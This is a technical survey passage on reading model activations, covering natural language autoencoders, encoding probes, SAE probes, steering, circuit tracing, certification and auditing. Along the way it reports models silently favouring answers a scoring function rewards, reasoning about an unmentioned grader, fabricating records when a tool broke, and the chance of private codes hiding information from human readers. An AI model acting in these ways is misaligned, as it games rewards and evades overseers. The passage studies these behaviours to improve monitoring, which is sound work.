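After an SAE learns its dictionary, someone has to label the latents. Two newer methods start from readable descriptions and measure how much of the activation can be rebuilt from them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a few short passages of English about an activation, then reconstructs the activation from that text alone. An *encoding probe* predicts activations from named linguistic features, such as parts of speech. NLAs recover most of an activation's variance, far more than a list of J-lens words does, but many of their statements are false.

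### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The rescaled activation replaces that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.

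The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the text, placed inside a fixed prompt, as input, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. It never receives the original activation or the input that produced it.

All activations are first scaled to length one, so the NLA reconstructs only their direction. If the angle between an activation and its reconstruction is $\theta$, the squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$.

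Training has two stages because a plain copy of the model was never trained to take an activation in place of an embedding, and it writes nonsense when given one. The first stage is a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. They then give Claude Opus 4.5 the passage, without the activation, and ask which four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. Claude's answers are therefore guesses about what the activation contains. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

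The second stage doesn't use Claude's answers. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, the reconstructor produces $\text{AR}(z)$, and the verbalizer receives the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because choosing words one at a time is not differentiable. In the NLAs for open-weight models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one description leads to a cosine of 0.8 and another to 0.6, their rewards are −0.4 and −0.8, so the first becomes more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty on the verbalizer's KL divergence from its warm-started version discourages it from drifting into a different way of writing.

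### Did the text become more informative?

Each doubling of the number of training steps increased the variance explained by NLAs by about the same amount. It reached 60 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, going from 38 to 71% took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. SAEs with 64 active latents explained about 86% of the variance in GPT-2 small outside its dominant direction, but the models, layers and scaling differ too much for a fair comparison with NLAs.

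NLAs can also be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), this made reconstruction noticeably worse only for the largest model.

Fraser-Taliente's team checked whether the text itself improved, using five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training on all five tests for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA explained less variance than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because the target models differ, but it suggests that variance explained is a poor way to rank NLAs for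 different models.

A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for cases where the NLA adds something. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations apparently held inferences that the model couldn't report when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the documents alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

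In 12 training runs, every score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, the NLAs' reconstructions continued to improve, but the NLAs became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful to the reconstructor replaced details useful to a reader in the text.

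### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

It is tempting to reason that if a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must describe the activation correctly. But consider what the reward measures. Apart from the rescaling, the best possible reconstruction from a text $z$ is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$:

$$\text{AR}^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z].$$

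A text therefore earns a high reward if the verbalizer writes it only for activations that are close together. It doesn't have to be true of them. (The reward also ignores any information that leaves this average unchanged, a limitation that *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tries to remove with a different training signal.)

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, turns this into a proof. Suppose a trained verbalizer swaps the words "French" and "Spanish" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If $\pi$ is the swap, the new reconstruction is

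$$\text{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z),$$

the same as before. Every reconstruction score is unchanged, but a person reading the text would always get the language wrong. So no score, however high, can establish by itself that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, let alone true. They rely on the warm start and the KL penalty to keep the verbalizer writing ordinary English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while variance explained went up.

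Even text in ordinary English can identify an activation without explaining it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose, would make the reconstruction little or no worse.

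The best reply is to edit the text and see how the model's behavior changes. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA text at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation. When the scale was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, although the edit worked only about half the time.

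This could have happened just because the edited text contained the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions showed that a scoring function rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, and adding the resulting difference, made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't name an odd number.

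Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits identify a state that affects the model's choice, but they don't accept that the state must be a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, for example, might respond in the same way. In both experiments, the evidence comes from the change in the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the input text. About 64% of claims about general themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

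They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more harm than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld read this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims matter most because they tend to be closest. The results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

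The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training should gradually eliminate them if true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge they would not have expected this. They advise reading NLA text for its themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They could test this advice only on claims about the input, because no transcript exists for checking claims about what the model is thinking.

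*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced claims instead of deleting them, changing each of 1,517 specific claims from an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative. The reconstruction got appreciably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, a similar procedure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the gist of the text. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the gist, so the verbalizer may be inventing details partly because the activation doesn't contain the real ones.

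The warm start also affects how accurate the text is. Denamganaï cites an independent study of Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers told Claude to write false statements for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% explained by a normally trained one. But a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the input, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's figure had been 21% at the end of the warm start, so reinforcement learning made the text less accurate in this smaller model.

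Text that is almost entirely false may reconstruct activations so well partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to lie. An NLA warm-started only on the final paragraph of Claude's answers, which concerns the last token, explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also vary with the topic in ways the reconstructor can learn.

In a more reassuring result from the same study, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start answer, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. The sentence took up space and, because it was the same for every activation, gave the reconstructor no useful information. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but not necessarily false text, which can help.

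Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs) reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model judge checked each claim about the input, raising the reward for true claims and lowering it for false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with no meaningful loss on most other tests. When they used this reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. The method also can't directly correct claims about the model's thinking, because the judge can't check them.

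### Information that a reader wouldn't see

A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle encode about 8,300 bits, 14 times as many as the SAE code in the earlier GPT-2 example. That is ample capacity for a private code. For example, the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym could carry information that the reconstructor uses but a person would miss.

Fraser-Taliente's team looked for such codes by rewriting the text without changing its meaning. Shuffling its bullet points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, reduced variance explained much more, but those changes also remove information that a reader could see. The team found little evidence of hidden codes, though they expect that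 enough training would produce them.

Paraphrasing would miss some codes. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "Spanish" for French, a good paraphrase would preserve the error. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models, where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five standard training runs, reconstruction came to depend on false wording. In one case, the verbalizer confidently stated a fact that the text hadn't reached yet, so the activation couldn't have contained it. When he used a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of such statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

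Denamganaï applied a similar test to two released NLAs and found signs of a private code in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Can a reader use the text to reject a false account?

Private codes don't explain the main weakness that Denamganaï found. For each of nearly a hundred conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and altered versions that changed one or two claims. Another model then used the NLA text to try to pick out the true account. Some altered versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so the score measures the gain over the result with text about a different conversation. A gain of 0% means the right text was no better than the wrong one, and 100% means the model always chose correctly.

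| What the judge read | Gain in picking the true account |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92 to 100% |
| NLA text, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| NLA text, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma-3-12B | 19% |
| Logit-lens tokens | at most 7% |

The NLA text was much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. This is expected, because the training rewards text for matching one activation and does not require it to rule out a similar but false account. However, methods that read the activation directly gained no more than about 30%, so a single activation may not contain all the details in an easily readable form.

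In another test, the prompt contained a hint that sometimes changed the model's answer. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the answer had changed because of the hint, but the NLA text never mentioned this. Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLAs also stopped improving early on a similar test, suspected that activations contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in these two models, the activations do contain it but the verbalizer leaves it out.

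The *activation oracle* in the table is a different kind of text reader, a language model that answers questions about an activation. Researchers train it on examples with known answers, such as those in Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), *LatentQA*. It has no reconstructor, so nothing measures how much of the activation its answers account for. However, a researcher can ask it directly about a property that might never appear in an NLA's description. The 19% probably understates what oracles can do, because Denamganaï asked only for a general description and used a layer the oracle wasn't trained on.

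The question can also mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request concerning electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The team considers an NLA's unprompted mention of something better evidence than an oracle's answer to a leading question.

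### Rebuilding activations from linguistic features

An encoding probe avoids invented details because its description comes from the input, not from the activation. For example, if its features include the part of speech of the current word, a grammar parser gets that label from the sentence. However, the probe can test only features that someone has thought of, so it would miss a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" unless someone had listed that plan as a feature.

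Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of an ordinary linear probe and fit a ridge regression that predicts the whole activation from many features at once. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression, and take the increase in unexplained variance as that group's contribution:

$$\text{contribution of } A = \text{UV}(\text{all features except } A) - \text{UV}(\text{all features}).$$

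In the earlier example, an ordinary probe could predict both position and negation perfectly, but an encoding probe would give position a contribution of 99% and negation a contribution of 1%.

The subtraction also helps with correlated features. An ordinary probe may appear to find parts of speech in an activation when it has found the identity of the word, since most words usually have the same part of speech. Suppose a regression on all features leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 45% without grammar, 55% without word identity and 75% without both. Grammar then explains 5 percentage points that word identity can't, and word identity explains 15 that grammar can't. Removing both loses 35 points, so the other 15 can be explained by either feature, and the subtraction assigns them to neither.

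Shen and colleagues used five groups of features:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | the probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | who is talking |
| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical role, position in the sentence and in its parse tree, and the size of both |
| Lexicon | a list of 100 numbers for each word, the same in every context |

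They applied them to wav2vec2, a speech model, and to versions of it fine-tuned for speech recognition and speaker identification. They also tested BERT, a text model, using syntax and lexicon.

A feature that a probe can identify more accurately does not necessarily account for more of the activation. In the original wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the current speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, yet removing either the acoustic or the phonetic features increased unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did. In the upper layers of the version trained to identify speakers, removing the speaker had the larger effect. The features together explained most of the variance in those layers, but almost none without the speaker. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds there with reasonable accuracy, although phonetic features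 contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

Word features contributed more than syntax features in BERT, the original wav2vec2 and its speech-recognition version. Syntax features still added something in all three models when word features were present, so the models' grammatical information does not come only from word identity. Both kinds of feature contributed more in BERT than in the speech models.

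The ranking of groups depends partly on their size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 word features to 25 numbers, as many as the acoustic group has, the word features kept only 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2. With 10 numbers, they kept 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore have more confidence in comparisons of the same group across models than in comparisons between groups. Linear regression may also miss features that the network represents nonlinearly. Because the measure is variance, a small contribution doesn't mean the network makes little use of a feature.

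## Which uses need an accurate reconstruction?

How much an inaccurate reconstruction matters depends on what happens to the part it misses. Someone who reads one property from an activation, or adds a direction to it, can leave the rest of the activation in place. Someone who traces a computation through a reconstruction replaces the activation with it, so later layers receive the reconstruction's errors. An auditor doesn't change the activation, but if the description leaves something out, they may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

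### Detecting a known property

Detecting a known property, such as harmful intent in a request, doesn't require reconstructing the activations. Developers can use labelled examples to fit a linear probe directly to the activations, and they now use such probes as safety monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than text classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how Anthropic combines linear probes with separate classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

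In 2025, two groups tested whether probes on SAE latents would do better. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a probe to the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

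Kantamneni's team used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing after seeing the test results would have biased the comparison in favor of SAEs. SAE probes scored best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and did no better than ordinary logistic regression when many labels were wrong.

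Each score is an AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the latent didn't respond to the phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC above 0.999. They also trained probes on SAE reconstructions to test whether the information missing from them mattered. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar requests to 0.039. A reconstruction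 can therefore seem to preserve a property when tested on familiar data but preserve it less well on new kinds of data. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team made research on SAEs a lower priority.

Improving the reconstruction doesn't reliably improve probing. Kantamneni's team tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but any gain in probing was too small to distinguish from chance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* lists this as a main lesson of the team's project.

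Linear probes can also fail on new combinations of features, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces to superposition. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, suppose the training data pair the second feature with either the first or the third, but never combine the first and third. To detect the first feature, a probe can use a direction that adds 1 for each unit of the first feature, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. On the training data, its output is positive whenever the first feature is present and negative whenever it is absent. But if a new input contains the first feature at strength 1 and the third at strength 2, the output is −1, and the probe misses the first feature.

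*Sparse coding* avoids this error by searching for the best code for each activation separately, rather than using a fixed encoder. Here, only one combination of at most two features with non-negative strengths reproduces the activation, and it has the correct strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that sparse coding recovered all three features in a similar toy problem, while an SAE failed on the new combination even when trained with the true features as labels. Reconstruction helps here because the code must also account for the third feature. This toy result hasn't overturned the results on real language models, where raw-activation probes generally did better than SAE probes on unfamiliar data.

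### Steering

To *steer* a model, one changes an activation while the model runs. Let $z$ be the SAE's code, $z'$ the code after the desired change and $D$ the dictionary. One can add only the difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + D(z'-z) = Dz' + (h-Dz).$$

The SAE's constant term cancels out, and the last bracket is the original reconstruction error, which this method adds back. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), using one latent. Doubling that latent and adding back the error (0, 1) gives (6, 1), so the second coordinate is preserved even though the SAE missed it. Steering therefore needs a direction with the right effect but doesn't need an accurate reconstruction.

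SAE latents often fail this requirement too. In 2025, the benchmark *AxBench* compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAE latents were not competitive.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied the same year, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, that the choice of latents was partly to blame. Researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, but the latents that respond most clearly to a concept are rarely the ones that make a model produce it. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to supervised methods. The SAE and its reconstruction error stayed the same.

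A direction can also change a model's output without the model being able to report it. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* split concept vectors for Llama-3.3-70B into a J-space component and a remainder, added each to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed a thought. The model named the concept 80% of the time for the J-space component and never for the remainder, even though the remainder made the concept's word much more likely in every trial. A researcher who relied on the model's reports would have missed this effect.

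### Discovering unknown properties

A probe can find only what someone has labelled. The case for SAEs is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, because a researcher can browse the latents for something unexpected. Their usefulness for this depends on how many of the network's features are in the dictionary, and variance explained is a poor guide to that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

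Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which reconstruction and explanation scores would both be excellent. A small set of latents reconstructs the activation perfectly, and thousands of others each detect a specific pair of adjacent tokens. The average latent is easy to explain, but the ones that carry most of the information may be meaningless. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's explanation score by how often it is active. They also changed the sparsity penalty to discourage latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, but the weighted explanation scores stayed the same or improved.

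Large dictionaries are also hard to search. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present a tool that maps latents by the similarity of their descriptions. They used it on 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model, and found a cluster for punctuation containing a rare latent for dashes and list markers. They didn't compare the tool with other methods, so it is unclear whether it finds more than they do. The tool also depends entirely on the descriptions, which can be wrong. Kantamneni's team found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

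So far, browsing latents has been most useful for finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. Kantamneni's team similarly used a latent for punctuation to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space.

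However, an ordinary probe could have revealed the punctuation problem too. Kantamneni's team trained a probe on the same dataset and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE had a clearer advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of the sentences. On those sentences, a single SAE latent matched the vote more often than a standard probe did, although the latent and the probe had about the same overall accuracy. An SAE is trained without the labels, so its latents can't learn the labels' errors.

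### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing aims to show how features at one layer produce features at later layers and finally the output. It needs a much more accurate reconstruction, because the features have to replace part of the network's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) sets out the main method. It replaces a model's MLPs with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. The resulting *replacement model* keeps the original attention modules but computes with sparse features where the original used MLP neurons.

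The best replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original about half the time. Small errors at each layer can cause this. If each of 18 replacements independently left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, all 18 would leave it unchanged $0.96^{18}$, or 48%, of the time. Real errors are not independent, since later layers can amplify or offset errors from earlier layers.

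To study one prompt, Ameisen's team measures the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, then adds it back as an *error node* in the graph. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, and the direct effects between features become linear, so one can add them up.

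Even with the exact match, the graph may not explain the answer. Suppose the score for "Austin" is 10, with 6 from named features and 4 from error nodes. The total is correct, but 40% of it comes from nodes that have no description and no incoming arrows to show what produced them. If another city scores 7, all from named features, "Austin" wins only because of the error nodes. The share of an answer that passes through error nodes is therefore more informative than the exact match.

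One can also adapt the network to the dictionary. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) froze an SAE inside a language model and fine-tuned the layers around it to match the original model's predictions. This removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss that the SAE had caused. But a circuit traced in the fine-tuned model might not exist in the original, since fine-tuning may have changed how the layers compute their answer.

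### Certifying a reconstruction

A splice test measures how a reconstruction performs on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a guarantee about new text from the same source. Their *proxy model* is the spliced network from that test, restricted to the latents that become active when they run the SAE on calibration text.

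Let $R(M)$ be the original model's expected loss on new text and $R(P)$ the proxy's. Then

$$R(M) \le R(P) + \varepsilon + \Delta\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss that reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new passage needs a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. They estimate the three unknown quantities from held-out text and add margins for sampling error. To keep $\Delta$ finite, they mix the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

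The guarantee assumes that the test passages are independent samples from one source and that nobody adjusts the model, SAE or pool after seeing them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly at random. A certificate does not show whether the latents have meaningful labels.

With 10,000 test passages, the certificates were informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For an SAE near the end of Llama-3-8B, the proxy's loss was 6.21 bits per token, $\varepsilon$ was 0.92 and the penalty for missing latents was 0.05. Adding sampling margins of about 0.75 gives a certificate of 7.92 bits, well below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess. With an eighth as much calibration text, about a quarter of the passages needed a missing latent, and the certificate rose to 12.05 bits.

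They also compared SAEs at different depths in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The last column is calculated as if test data were unlimited, so it leaves out the sampling margins.

| Layer | Top prediction unchanged | Average change in loss | Best possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.42 bits | 26.3 bits |
| 12 | 14.7% | 6.84 bits | 19.3 bits |
| 16 | 18.1% | 5.45 bits | 17.05 bits |
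| 20 | 36.2% | 3.45 bits | 12.5 bits |
| 24 | 46.6% | 2.61 bits | 10.7 bits |
| 30 | 67.0% | 0.92 bits | 7.2 bits |

No amount of test data could produce an informative certificate at layers 4 to 16. Later layers did better partly because their reconstructions were more accurate and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the error. Depth made much less difference in GPT-2 Small. The researchers kept only the 64 largest latents, even for SAEs that may have been trained with a different rule, and this may explain some of the damage in early layers.

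An informative certificate is a low standard. The model's own loss was 5.29 bits per token. Reconstruction usually increases this loss, and the bound counts the increase twice, once in the proxy's loss and once in $\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, reconstruction could therefore add up to about 5.8 bits per token and the certificate would still be informative. Layer 20 passes even though reconstruction changes the top prediction almost two thirds of the time. Testing the original model directly gives a much tighter bound on its loss. The framework is more useful for comparing layers and locating the source of an error than for declaring an SAE trustworthy.

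### Testing readers that report words

The J-lens and NLAs produce words rather than a code for running the network. Benchmarks for the lenses therefore test whether a lens finds a concept that the model should be using. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the six tasks from the original J-lens study, which cover intermediate facts in two-step questions, intermediate results in arithmetic, concepts in multilingual text, planned rhymes, corrected typos, and unstated ideas such as a passage's genre.

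*How to track your tangent space* scores a target word by the best rank it reaches at any layer in a band. This score is suitable for checking whether a concept ever appears. For following a computation as it develops, a suitable score is the share of layers at which the word ranks in the top ten. If a word ranks first at one of ten layers and 500th at the others, its best rank is 1, but it is in the top ten at only 10% of layers.

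*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* compares the two lenses by the share of layers on five similar tasks. The R-lens, whose altered backward pass limits errors that build up over many layers, did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest models, and its lead grew with model size. Removing R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also generally harmed two-step reasoning more than removing the corresponding J-lens directions, so the R-lens probably isn't just better at guessing suitable words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested, but it used one small model and a lens fitted on at most 150 passages.

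These benchmarks measure how often a lens finds a known concept, but not how often it shows a false one. False claims are a serious problem for text readers. Denamganaï quotes another evaluation in which almost every NLA description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

### Auditing

An auditor looks for things a model hasn't written, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the J-lens showed "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug nobody had pointed out, and "injection" and "fake" when search results contained a hidden attempt to manipulate it. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Such findings can be useful even if the method describes little of the activation, because they give the auditor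 something specific to check.

Denamganaï points out that a model computes its activations from the transcript, so they add no information on any question that the transcript settles. Their potential value lies in questions about the model's own processing, but even there the benefit is uncertain. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation readers, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

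The J-lens can miss something the model represents, as it did with tense. On the word "Verona", the R-lens, a small modification of the J-lens, ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. An auditor using only the J-lens would have missed this concept.

The results also depend on which words are looked for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores at the start of a model's reply to predict whether the model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness. The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.53, close to chance, with Anthropic's word list, and 0.72 with a longer list and a comparison between two groups of words. The longer list still did no better than chance on one of the four sets.

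Bazzani and Mossing found that the layer and token position of an activation also matter. They applied an NLA to models trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. The secret also showed up mostly in activations from the start of the model's reply, so averaging activations over many tokens to save time hid it. If only one of 64 tokens carries a signal, averaging makes that signal 64 times weaker.

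Averaging had the opposite effect when a model made up information because a tool was broken. The NLA's descriptions of such output sometimes included phrases like "mock license records", and these became more common as the average covered more of the invented passage. Almost every token in the passage carried the signal, and averaging removed unrelated details. Detection fell once the average extended beyond the passage.

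How much an auditor should infer from silence depends on the reader's detection rate. Suppose a reader mentions a property 30% of the time when it is present and 5% when it is absent, and the auditor initially considers both equally likely. A mention raises the probability that it is present from 50% to 86%. Silence lowers it only to 42%, because

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.95}\approx 0.42.$$

An auditor has to estimate these detection rates by testing the reader on models where the property is known to be present or absent, because variance explained doesn't provide them.

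The measure of fidelity to check, and the likely failure, therefore differ from one use to the next:

| Use | Measure that matters most | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | accuracy of the readout on unfamiliar data | a probe that works in testing but fails on another language, a new jailbreak or a new combination of features |
| Steering | effect on the output, including side effects | a latent with a convincing label that barely changes the output |
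| Discovering unknown properties | share of real features found and accuracy of their labels | missing features, or a latent with the wrong label |
| Tracing circuits | agreement of the replacement model and the share of the answer that passes through error nodes | a clear graph that leaves out an important step |
| Certifying predictions | change in loss on new text from the same source | a valid certificate for a reconstruction that often changes the answer |
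| Auditing | detection and false-claim rates for the property in question | treating silence as proof of absence, or believing an invented detail |

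## Can one coordinate system serve both purposes?

Someone who wants to detect a property, steer a model and trace its circuits may currently need a different description of the same activation for each job. It would be more convenient to have one set of coordinates that rebuilds the activation accurately, gives a description short enough to read, and matches what the network computes. Some researchers think the network's own neurons already come close to this, while others expect a large enough dictionary to provide it. Still others argue that activations alone can't determine the right coordinates, because the right coordinates depend on what later layers do with the activations. There may be no such set, in which case researchers would need several descriptions and a record of what each one leaves out.

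### The network's own neurons

A list of every neuron's value describes an MLP's hidden layer exactly, but researchers turned away from neurons because they couldn't interpret them. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

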